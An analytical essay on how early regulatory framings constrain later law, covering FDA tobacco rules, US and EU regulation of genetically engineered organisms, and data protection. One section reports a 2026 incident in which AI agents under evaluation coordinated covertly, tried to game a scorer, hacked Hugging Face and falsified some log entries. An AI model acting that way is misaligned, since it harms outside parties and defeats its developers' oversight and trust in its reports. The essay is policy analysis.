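# How the first regulatory framing of a technology limits what rules can later cover

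## How a definition of the problem becomes a legal power

A regulatory framing is how lawmakers define the problem when they first write rules for a technology. Most technologies can be framed in several ways. A social network can be treated as a privacy problem, a source of harmful content or a monopoly, and each framing leads to different legal definitions, a different agency in charge and a different group of professionals who build careers on the subject. Political scientists and lawyers have argued for decades that the first framing tends to last. Officials who face a new danger use the powers they already have, which were designed for an earlier one.

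This matters for artificial intelligence because much of the law that applied to AI in 2026 began as law about personal data, product safety, online content or competition. It is far from clear that such law covers a newer risk, loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's direction in a way they cannot promptly stop or correct. How much early framings limit later rules is an open question. The long American fight over cigarettes is a good first case because it began with a failed attempt to extend an old law and ended with the passage of a new one.

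### Cigarettes as drug-delivery devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws its main powers from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act addresses the problem of medicines and medical devices that are unsafe or do not work. From 1914 onward, the FDA and its predecessor repeatedly told Congress that they had no authority over cigarettes unless the seller made medical claims, but the FDA reversed this position in August 1996.

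The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) sets out the FDA's reasoning. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition of "drug" includes articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and nicotine acts on the brain to sustain addiction, stimulate, calm and control weight. The FDA argued that manufacturers intended these effects because they were foreseeable, because people smoked to get them, and because the companies' own research and statements showed that they designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. The FDA also classed cigarettes as "combination products" because they contained both a drug and the parts that delivered it. This let the agency use its device powers, which were more flexible than its drug powers. It banned sales to anyone under 18, required retailers to check photo identification for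 buyers under 27, restricted vending machines to adult-only places and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text. It focused on minors because 82% of adult smokers had smoked their first cigarette before 18.

Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the definition of a drug could cover nicotine, and ruled on other grounds. The Act allows a drug or device to stay on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, meaning that its benefit to the user outweighs its risk. The FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if cigarettes were devices, the agency would have to ban them. Yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all on the assumption that tobacco would remain on sale. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that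 products the FDA could neither call safe nor remove "simply do not fit".

The FDA had anticipated this objection and argued that a ban would itself be dangerous, since addicted smokers would go into withdrawal or turn to a black market. It said a judgment about safety should include these consequences. The majority answered that comparing the effects of regulatory choices is a different inquiry from the one the Act prescribes. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, responds with an example in which unregulated smoking kills 4 people in every 1,000, regulated smoking kills 1, and a ban kills 2 because of the black market. An agency required to choose the ban would double the death rate compared with regulation. Breyer thought it perverse to read a health statute that way, especially when its section on banned devices provides that the FDA "may" ban a dangerous one.

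Nine years later, Congress gave the FDA the power it had lacked. The *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) placed tobacco under its own chapter of the 1938 Act instead of the chapter on drugs and devices. The FDA could now set standards for what goes into a cigarette, including the level of nicotine, while adults could still buy cigarettes.

### The five elements of a statutory hook

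A statutory hook is the wording in a law that gives an authority power to act. It has five elements: what the law covers, whom it binds, what event triggers it, which harms count, and what the authority can order. The two tobacco regimes differ on nearly all of them.

| Element | Drug and device law, applied to cigarettes | The 2009 tobacco chapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Articles intended to affect the body; the Court left open whether cigarettes qualify | Products made or derived from tobacco for human consumption |
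| Whom it binds | Those who make and sell drugs and devices | Tobacco manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers, but not growers |
| What event triggers it | Entry into interstate commerce; for new drugs and high-risk devices, the request to market them | Manufacture, marketing and distribution, with advance review of some products |
| Which harms count | Risk to the user, weighed against therapeutic benefit | For products sold as less harmful, the health of the whole population, non-users included |
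| What the authority can order | Conditions on sale, but removal if no use is safe (the majority's reading) | Product standards and limits on sales and advertising, with adult sales continuing |

The FDA's 1996 attempt failed in the bottom two rows. Its reading of "drug" was at least arguable, but the law's concept of harm was built for medicine, and its remedies ended in a ban on any product with no medical benefit. A failure in any one row is enough to leave an authority without a usable power, yet people who ask whether an old law "covers" a new technology usually check only the top row.

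### How a framing outlives its authors

A problem definition persists through three channels: legal text, agency jurisdiction and expert community.

An early framing limits later rules most visibly through the text of the statute. A definition stays in force until the legislature votes to change it. Judges read it in light of the whole statute, so they interpret a word like "safe" according to the law's original purpose in every new case. Later laws can add further limits. The cigarette labelling laws barred federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on the packet, which took away one of the FDA's ordinary tools decades before the agency tried to regulate tobacco.

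Agency jurisdiction works through what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), called policy images and venues. An image is how officials and the public understand an issue, and a venue is an institution with authority to decide it. The two reinforce each other. In the 1950s, the image of nuclear power as cheap, modern energy helped keep the subject under the control of a small group of officials whose job was to promote it, which gave them strong reason to maintain that image. Opponents who lose in one venue can look for another that will accept a different image, and policy can change quickly when they find one.

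Tobacco policy had a venue of this kind. In January 1964, a week after the Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed health warnings for cigarette packs and advertising. Congress took over in 1965 by passing a labelling law. For the next three decades, federal policy focused mainly on informing consumers, usually through warnings. When the FDA called smoking "a pediatric disease" in 1996, it offered a new image of the problem and, with it, a case for moving tobacco policy to a new venue.

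The third channel is the experts on whom governments rely. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Peter Haas described epistemic communities: networks of professionals with recognised competence in a field, who share beliefs about causes and values, agree on what counts as evidence, and pursue a common policy project. Governments rely on them most when they are uncertain about a problem. Haas was interested mainly in how such groups bring new ideas into international politics, so his theory does not by itself predict that experts will defend an old framing. But training and careers tie experts to one definition of the problem, and legislators consider which agency already employs them. When Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in 2009, one reason was the expertise the agency had built up on medicines. In the Act's findings, Congress described the FTC as an agency concerned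 with practices that deceive consumers, and declared that only the FDA had the scientific expertise to carry out the whole Act.

These channels are more than plain inertia because they involve feedback. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines path dependence as a process of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next more attractive relative to the alternatives. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the share of red rises from a half to two-thirds; by the hundredth draw, a single ball moves the share by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but it can do so at almost any value, and the early draws have the most influence on which. In regulation,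 the equivalent of the extra ball is the cost of setting up an agency, the skill its staff acquire, the compliance systems that companies build around its rules, and everyone's expectation that the arrangement will last. Pierson concludes that small or accidental events can have large effects, and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse.

Cigarettes are an unusually strong case of path dependence. The FDA said it had no authority over them, and Congress wrote labelling laws with that position in place. In 2000 the Supreme Court majority treated those laws as ratifying the FDA's position, so a view the agency could once have freely abandoned now limited its power. Persistence alone would not prove path dependence, since a rule may last simply because people still want it. The case is stronger because lawmakers considered the alternative early on. In 1929 Congress considered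 and rejected a bill to bring tobacco under the food and drug law, and in 1963 members introduced several more.

### Four routes of change

Much legal change is slow and undramatic, but theories of path dependence describe long periods of stability broken by rare crises. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen criticized this weakness in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and sorted gradual change into types, four of which are useful here. Conversion puts an existing law to a new purpose without changing its text. Layering adds new rules to an old law and leaves its structure in place. Drift happens when a law stays the same while the world changes, so that it covers less of what matters. Replacement, which Streeck and Thelen call displacement, introduces a new law that starts from a different definition of the problem.

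James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), tied the routes to two conditions: how easily defenders of the existing rules can block change, and how much discretion the rules leave to whoever applies them. Conversion is likely where blocking is hard and discretion is wide. Where blocking is easy, reformers tend to layer if discretion is narrow, and the law tends to drift if discretion is wide. Replacement requires weak defenders. The FDA's defeat roughly matches their prediction, since the agency tried conversion against an industry that could go to court and had allies in Congress.

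Drift can also be deliberate. In a 2004 article on American social policy, Jacob Hacker argued that opponents who lacked the votes to repeal popular programmes could get much of what they wanted by blocking updates while new economic risks emerged that the programmes didn't cover. A company that benefits from an outdated definition has the same incentive to keep it unchanged.

The 2009 Act was layering in form, since it added a chapter to an old statute, but it also replaced the consumer-information account of smoking with one about a dangerous product that would stay on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, the chapter at first applied to cigarettes, loose tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and the FDA could extend it to any other product that met the definition of a tobacco product, a power it used in 2016. The Act soon drifted, however,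 because that definition required a product "made or derived from tobacco". A growing number of companies, some of them makers of the e-cigarette brands most popular with children, switched to synthetic nicotine, in what the FDA (2022) called an attempt to evade regulation. Congress then added another layer, an amendment in force since 14 April 2022 that extends the agency's authority to nicotine from any source, according to the FDA (2023).

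### When the wording is a poor proxy

Synthetic nicotine shows that a legal definition can fail even when lawmakers understand the problem. In 2009 Congress was worried about addiction and disease, and it used "derived from tobacco" as a stand-in for the products that cause them. The stand-in stopped working once chemists could make nicotine without tobacco. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this kind of failure in general terms. It borrows from AI safety research, where "misspecification" describes a system that pursues a measurable substitute for what its designers wanted. In a well-known example, a program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to collect points by driving in circles and never finished the race. Legal rules rely on similar substitutes. A rule against "vehicles" in a park may be meant to protect quiet, clean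 air or the safety of walkers, and it works only as long as what counts as a vehicle matches what the rule is meant to keep out.

A proxy can cover too little or too much. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes when it passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which set up a royalty scheme for home copying of music. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its files from a computer, an appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, and acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate" the Act. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal it and start again.

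Numerical proxies can become outdated as technology improves. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and had reached 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet this type of threshold stayed in force until 2006. The article warns that the same could happen to rules that identify dangerous AI models by the computing power used in training, such as the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. Between 2017 and 2021 the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. As training gets cheaper, more developers cross any fixed threshold, while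 models below it gain abilities that once required more computing power.

All the article's cases are failures, so they show how proxies fail but give little idea of how often. Some of its remedies, such as frequent review and fast updating, are sensible. Another is to state a rule's purpose in its text, but by the article's own account there is little empirical evidence either way on whether this helps. More importantly, a bad proxy is easier to fix than a bad framing. Once lawmakers agree on the purpose, they can change the words, as Congress did with nicotine and Nevada did with cars. No change to the definition of "drug" would have saved the FDA's case in 2000, because the Act's whole idea of safety came from medicine.

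### Other explanations for the same outcome

A law may fail to cover a new danger for reasons unrelated to its framing. Industry interests, constitutional limits, political deadlock and lack of will are common explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

If industry interests explain the outcome, results should follow what the big companies want, however the statute defines the problem, and the law should change when a major company switches sides. Tobacco fits this fairly well. A federal statute still in force in 2000 called tobacco marketing one of the "greatest basic industries of the United States", and the Supreme Court majority cited the industry's economic and political weight as a reason to doubt that Congress had implicitly given the FDA authority over it. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 Act, while its main competitors opposed it.

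Deadlock looks different, because bills fail in both directions. Congress rejected proposals to give the FDA authority over tobacco and, after 1995, proposals to take it away. To Breyer, this record proved only that Congress "could not muster the votes" for either. CancerNetwork's *FDA Has No Power to Regulate Tobacco* reported that after the ruling, President Clinton and members of both parties asked Congress to act, but the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, did not agree that FDA regulation was needed. If deadlock is the cause, a change of office-holders should break it without any new idea about the problem. The 2009 Act passed within months of a change of president.

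The Constitution explains a rule's failure only if the rule would have failed even with express authority from the legislature. That might have been true of the advertising limits. The tobacco companies argued that the limits violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the courts decided the case without ruling on that argument. The Constitution did not bar the FDA's authority over cigarettes as such, since Congress expressly granted that authority in the 2009 Act.

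When an agency's new leaders act under a statute whose text has not changed, they show that its earlier inaction reflected a lack of will. The FDA did this in 1995 and 1996 when it claimed authority over tobacco, which means that its inaction for some eighty years came at least partly from its own choice of interpretation. Lack of will and early framing overlap as explanations here, because the Supreme Court majority that rejected the claim treated the FDA's long record of disclaiming authority as context for what Congress had meant. An agency that announces early on that a subject is outside its powers may therefore limit what it can regulate later.

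Framing explains a regulatory failure only when officials are willing to act, have political support and face no constitutional bar, but still fail because of the wording and structure of existing law. By that standard, it explains why the FDA lost in court, and why it lost on safety and remedies. It explains much less of the nine years that followed, for which deadlock and industry pressure are more likely explanations.

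### The Hugging Face incident

Older laws can now be tested against a single AI incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that can run software and carry out long tasks by itself. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measured how well agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

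The fullest outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, working with staff from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact on an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The attack grew out of that effort, and the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators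 evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, all on a small scale, which is a problem for any law that relies on a company's own logs.

The agents harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached its live systems, including five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, though the company found no unauthorised software changes that had shipped to users. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the hacking while it was happening. OpenAI therefore could not stop it promptly, so the incident meets the definition of loss of control, though in a limited and temporary form.

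The details warrant some caution. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They relied on data OpenAI supplied, had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and published under an agreement that let OpenAI redact non-public information. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

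The framing of the event is also in dispute. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argued that the "rogue AI" story is self-serving hype that steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. METR's findings, published four weeks later, support parts of both her account and the "rogue AI" story. The agents coordinated on a scale that no one had directed, but they did so in a test that OpenAI had designed and whose isolation failed. A legislature that attributed the event only to faulty security would write a different law from one that attributed it only to the agents' behavior.

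The incident is a demanding test because of where it happened. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. No one had put that model on the market, so a law triggered by sale or release would not have applied to it. It was running inside the company, which is known as internal deployment, so there were no users for user protections to cover. Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's customer nor, in this evaluation, its partner.

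The five elements turn these facts into questions for any law already on the books in July 2026:

- Did it cover a model that nobody outside the company could use?
- Did it bind OpenAI as a developer, or only sellers, operators and users?
- Could training or testing trigger it, or only release or actual damage?
- Did harm to a third party count, and did loss of control count even where the damage was small?
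- Could an authority have ordered the company to contain the agents, stop the evaluation or report what had happened?

American hacking law shows how the test works. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. It plausibly covers Hugging Face's servers, and its drafters meant to protect the owners of hacked computers. But it may not cover a break-in by some 700 AI agents. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human being who intended the break-in, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended this one. The offence also begins with the access itself, so the Act gives no authority power over how a company contains its agents beforehand. Lawmakers and lawyers have been debating whether to use this Act, the FTC's powers or new federal legislation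 against the companies behind such hacks. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) found that existing law may offer no clear answer, and California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the same Act as an example of a law that covers too much, because a literal reading would make criminals of people who share a password or check social media at work.

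## Genetic engineering: two first definitions of one technology

In the late 1980s, officials in the United States and the European Community had to decide how to define genetically engineered organisms for regulation. Both had the same science to work from, and almost nothing was on sale yet. US officials treated an engineered organism as an ordinary product that existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant health could cover, while European officials regulated the act of engineering itself. Comparing the nearly forty years of results is the closest thing to a test of how strongly a first definition limits later rules, though a loose one, because the two sides also differed in their politics, farm trade and courts.

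### Plant pests

The White House set out the American position in June 1986 in a policy statement, the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided the work among the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA without creating any new law, so each agency had to base its actions on statutes that Congress had passed for other purposes.

At the Department of Agriculture, the job went to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which tries to keep insects, weeds and crop diseases from spreading. Its main tool was the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957. An engineered tomato is not a pest in any ordinary sense, so in 1987 APHIS wrote a rule that depended on how the developer had made the plant. If the developer had used a plant pest, APHIS presumed that the result might be one too. The US District Court for the Northern District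 of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that this covered most engineered plants of the time, because the usual technique used pest material. Engineers carried new genes into a plant with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA into their cells. They removed the tumour-causing genes, but the bacterium still legally counted as a pest, so the developer needed a permit to move the plant between states or grow it outdoors. From 1993 a developer could petition APHIS to release a plant from the rule by submitting extensive data on its pest risk.

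The rule began to fail once developers could engineer plants without using plant pests. Scotts, a lawn-care company, had engineered creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass, to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The grass contained some DNA from plant pests, so APHIS regulated it. Pollen and seed spread from test fields in Oregon in 2003, and Scotts later paid a $500,000 penalty. For its next glyphosate-tolerant grass, a Kentucky bluegrass, the company took DNA from other plants and shot it into the cells with a gene gun. In July 2011 APHIS told Scotts that the bluegrass fell outside the rule because it was made without any material from plant pests. Both grasses had the same new trait and raised the same worry that a grass resistant to a common weedkiller would spread.

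Gene editing widened the gap because CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, can change a plant without leaving foreign DNA behind. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used it to delete a few letters of DNA from a gene that helps turn white button mushrooms brown. APHIS replied in April 2016 that its rules did not cover the mushroom. Few people would call that outcome dangerous, but the reply depended largely on the absence of pest DNA. APHIS would probably have given the same answer for an edited crop with a more worrying trait, as long as the crop was not itself a pest.

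Even when the rule covered a plant, it did not cover every harm the plant might cause. Farmers and campaigners sued over APHIS's decision to release glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa from regulation because they feared the crop would cross-pollinate with conventional alfalfa and increase herbicide use. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that these were not plant-pest harms. Once APHIS had concluded that the alfalfa was not a plant pest, it had no power to keep regulating it.

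### Animals as drugs

The FDA faced a similar problem with animals, and solved it with the definition of a drug that it had once tried to apply to cigarettes. In guidance issued in 2009, it reasoned that DNA inserted into an animal is meant to affect the animal's body and is therefore a new animal drug. This definition was attractive because a company needs approval to sell a new animal drug but can often sell a new food without it.

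AquaBounty, which had given Atlantic salmon an extra growth-hormone gene, had to show that the gene, as a "drug", was safe for the fish and effective, meaning that it made them grow faster. The FDA approved the salmon in November 2015, about twenty years after the company first approached it. In 2019 a federal court upheld the FDA's authority over the salmon under the same wording that had failed to give it authority over tobacco, probably because a salmon, unlike a cigarette, can pass a test of safety and effectiveness. But drug law directed attention away from the environment, and in 2020 the same court found that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild.

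Review before sale still had some value. In 2019, FDA scientists reported that cattle edited to be hornless also carried bacterial DNA that the developers had missed, including antibiotic resistance genes. This is a reason to review engineered organisms because of how they were made, even when the intended change is harmless.

### The 2020 rewrite and its defeat in court

Congress had meanwhile given APHIS a better legal basis for regulating plants. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 defined a "noxious weed" as any plant that can damage crops, livestock, public health or the environment, among other things. That definition could cover an engineered grass whatever genetic material it contained. But APHIS's own weed rules listed plants by botanical group and treated engineered and ordinary versions alike. Restricting the Scotts bluegrass under those rules would have meant also restricting the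 ordinary bluegrass that grows in lawns across the country.

APHIS announced in 2004 that it might use its power over noxious weeds in its rules on engineered plants, and the department's inspector general urged it to do so in 2005 and again in 2015. APHIS proposed a rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another rule in January 2017, warning that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" under the existing approach, but withdrew it that November after commenters said it would hinder innovation.

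The third attempt succeeded in May 2020, with a different approach. APHIS would now look at a plant's new trait and how it worked, instead of asking whether a pest had supplied DNA. The new rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and it left out the weed power. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, APHIS wanted to end a habit of "regulate first, analyze later". The American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update* reports that more than 200 crops went through the new process in four years.

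Farm and food-safety groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck the rule down. He rejected their argument that the 2000 Act obliged APHIS to use its authority over weeds, but he faulted the agency's reasoning. APHIS had spent over a decade describing the old approach to weeds as inadequate, then kept it without answering its own criticisms. It had also exempted changes achievable through conventional breeding, assuming that such breeding was safe enough, and ignored a 2002 study in which the National Academy of Sciences called such an assumption "not scientifically justified".

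The 1987 trigger therefore came back because APHIS had explained its reasoning badly, and the ruling allowed the agency to try again with better reasons. Neither side asked the judge to reconsider, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its January 2025 *Order re Mootness*. APHIS restarted its old procedures on various dates between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*.

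The restored system was still in use in late 2026. In August, APHIS released from regulation an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight, according to *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026). The developers had to show that the tree, which was designed to survive a plant disease, was not a plant pest. In November, the agency announced a petition for an engineered corn, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

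### The European definition and the 2018 ruling

The European Community's 1990 directive defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" by mating or natural recombination. Anyone who wanted to release a GMO, for a trial or for sale, first had to assess the environmental risk and obtain consent. A 2001 directive replaced it, keeping the core of the definition but putting more weight on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the science is certain. Two regulations in 2003 added rules on food, labelling and traceability.

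A definition based on method had a problem from the start because it also covered mutagenesis, an established breeding technique. For decades breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and had sold the useful plants that resulted. These changes were not natural, but regulating them would have disrupted ordinary plant breeding, so the directives exempted mutagenesis. When CRISPR arrived in 2012, developers could argue that it, too, merely caused mutations.

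A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and several other groups took the opposite view in a case about herbicide-tolerant crops, and the French courts referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-528/16. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, thought the exemption was broad enough to cover newer kinds of mutagenesis. The Court disagreed on 25 July 2018. It held that any organism produced by mutagenesis is a GMO under the directive's definition, and it relied on a passage in the preamble to limit the exemption to techniques with a long safety record. Methods that had emerged mainly since 2001 had no such record, and the Court thought their risks might resemble those of inserting foreign genes. It concluded that exempting them would defeat the law's precautionary purpose.

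The two systems sorted the same kinds of organism very differently:

| Organism | What the developer did | US plant-pest rule | EU directive after 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotts' herbicide-tolerant bentgrass | Inserted DNA, some of it from plant pests | Covered | Covered |
| Scotts' herbicide-tolerant bluegrass | Inserted DNA from other plants | Not covered | Covered |
| Slow-browning mushroom | Deleted a few letters of DNA with CRISPR | Not covered | Covered |
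| Herbicide-tolerant sunflowers | Treated seed with a chemical to cause random mutations | Not covered | Exempt |

Neither system sorted organisms by what they do. The American plant-pest rule also depended on how an organism was made, although it covered a narrower range of processes. American officials nonetheless said they regulated products and not processes.

Both systems covered experiments before anything was on sale, because developers needed permission for outdoor trials. A companion European directive of 1990 also governed work with engineered microorganisms inside closed laboratories. Such laboratory work is the closest biological parallel to the internal testing behind the Hugging Face incident.

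After 2018, European law covered gene-edited plants, but developers had almost no way to comply with it. They had to supply a method for detecting and identifying their genetic change. That is feasible for foreign DNA, but a small edit can look exactly like a natural mutation. Alexandra Molitorisová and Aleksandra Hubar-Kołodziejczyk, in Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), call the result a regulatory limbo in which authorisation was impossible in practice.

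### The regulation on new genomic techniques

National governments asked the European Commission for a study in 2019. According to its own timeline, the Commission published the study in 2021 and proposed a new law in July 2023. Negotiators argued most fiercely about patents. Parliament at first wanted to bar them for gene-edited plants, governments were deadlocked, and the two sides reached a deal only in December 2025. According to the Council of the EU's voting record, six governments then voted against the text and three, including Germany's, abstained. Parliament approved it on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules still govern these plants.

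It creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once national authorities have verified a plant's status, most GMO requirements no longer apply, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the plants. Category 2 covers the rest, which stay under the GMO rules with some adjustments. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) adds that a plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit.

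The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents this as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics instead of how they were made. The shift is only partial, because a breeder who makes a change with CRISPR must apply for verification, while one who makes the same change with radiation needs none. The boundary between the categories is also a numerical proxy. An inserted or substituted stretch can be no longer than 20 base pairs, the units of DNA, and the number of changes within a single gene is limited. Verfassungsblog finds the scientific basis for these distinctions thin, but the Commission can adjust them without a new law, which the older definitions did not allow.

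This is layering, in the sense used for tobacco. The 2001 directive remains in force, and the new regulation exempts one group of plants from most of it. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms have no comparable exemption, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

Opponents can also use the old definition to challenge the new law. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation, and a group led by German organic breeders has brought a separate case (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, September 2026). According to the campaign group SAFE (2026), Slovakia's argument rests on the 2018 ruling that all such plants are GMOs. On its own, that argument looks weak, because the Court was interpreting a directive, which legislators may depart from by passing a new law.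 Slovakia will probably need to show that the regulation breaches the EU treaties, for instance by giving too little weight to precaution.

### Framing, food scares and trade

The institutions involved explain Europe's choice of definition better than food scares do. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986, other countries were preparing theirs, and the European Commission wanted common rules for the single market. The Commission's environment department led the drafting, while in Washington the work went to agencies that already regulated crops, pesticides and food. Food scares are a popular explanation for European strictness, but they came too late to explain the definition. The Commission made its first proposal in 1988, eight years before the British government acknowledged a probable link between mad cow disease and human deaths.

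Scares and public opinion explain much of what happened next. European governments approved several engineered crops under the 1990 directive, including MON810 maize in 1998. Later that year they stopped approving new ones and did not resume until 2004. The definition of a GMO stayed the same throughout. Since 2015, EU countries have also been able to ban cultivation of crops that the EU has authorised. According to Blenkinsop (2026), in *EU court affirms right of EU countries to prohibit GMO crops*, the Court upheld an Italian ban in February 2026 against a farmer who had been fined €50,000 for planting MON810. Even a coalition opposed to the new regulation, quoted in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, attributes the near-absence of engineered crops from European fields to consumers and the market more than to the law.

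Trade interests are also consistent with the broad pattern of American regulation. The United States exports large amounts of engineered maize and soy, and its seed and biotechnology companies have favoured light regulation. Two of their trade associations joined the defence of the 2020 rule in court and lost. Commercial pressure helps explain why APHIS wrote a lenient rule, but not why the older rule returned.

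None of these forces can explain why the rules cover some products and not others. Public opinion may make a country strict or lenient, but it doesn't explain why one of Scotts' grasses was regulated and the other wasn't, or why a mutation caused by radiation is exempt when the same mutation made with CRISPR is covered. Those results came from the legal definitions. The 2018 ruling is the strongest evidence that framing matters, because the Court relied on the legislators' original purpose to extend the law to a technology that barely existed when they wrote it. Bobek's opposite reading is a reason for some caution, since it means the text left the judges a choice.

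The American case is weaker evidence that statutes bind regulators. In 2000 Congress loosened the statutory definition enough for APHIS to look beyond pests, but the agency kept the first definition in its regulations and habits, and for twenty years it failed to build the broader language into its rules on engineered plants.

England inherited the European definition and then left the EU. Parliament passed a law on "precision bred" organisms in 2023, five years after the Court's ruling and three years before the EU adopted its own. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) notes that the two laws treat such plants similarly, and that the English law also provides a framework for animals. The comparison suggests that much of the EU's delay came from the number of governments and institutions that had to agree, although it is imperfect because the British government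 was keener on gene editing than several EU members.

The EU took 36 years to revise its first definition, from the 1990 directive to the 2026 regulation, and the new rules will not apply until 2028. The revision took a court ruling that made the old law unworkable for gene-edited plants, then eight years of studies and negotiation. Some had expected an earlier revision. Verfassungsblog cites a 1992 letter in which the European consumers' organisation BEUC told the Commission that a faster procedure could follow for some products once regulators had gained experience. The Commission also failed to deliver a required report on how the 2001 directive was working.

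APHIS took 33 years to replace its 1987 trigger, even though it could do so without a vote in Congress. But a single judge could also undo the change, and the new rule lasted four and a half years. At the end of 2026, whether US rules covered an engineered plant again depended on whether its developer had used a plant pest.

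## Data protection: AI regulated through personal data

European data protection law covers information that relates to an identifiable person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, does not mention artificial intelligence, but an Italian authority used it to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the chatbot's launch. Officials and judges have also applied it to credit scores and training data, and possibly to the insides of language models. Data protection is therefore a good candidate for an early framing that can deal with a new danger, if any can.

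### From databanks to the GDPR

In the mid-1960s, American officials proposed a National Data Center to bring together the federal government's records about citizens. Congress held hostile hearings and the plan died. Several European governments had similar ambitions, and the first data protection laws were a reaction to them. Hesse, a West German state, passed one in 1970 that covered its own administration's computers. Sweden's 1973 law required anyone keeping a computerised register of people to get a permit from a new Data Inspection Board. In France, *Le Monde* revealed in 1974 that officials planned to link government files on the whole population in a project named SAFARI, and the outcry led to a law in 1978.

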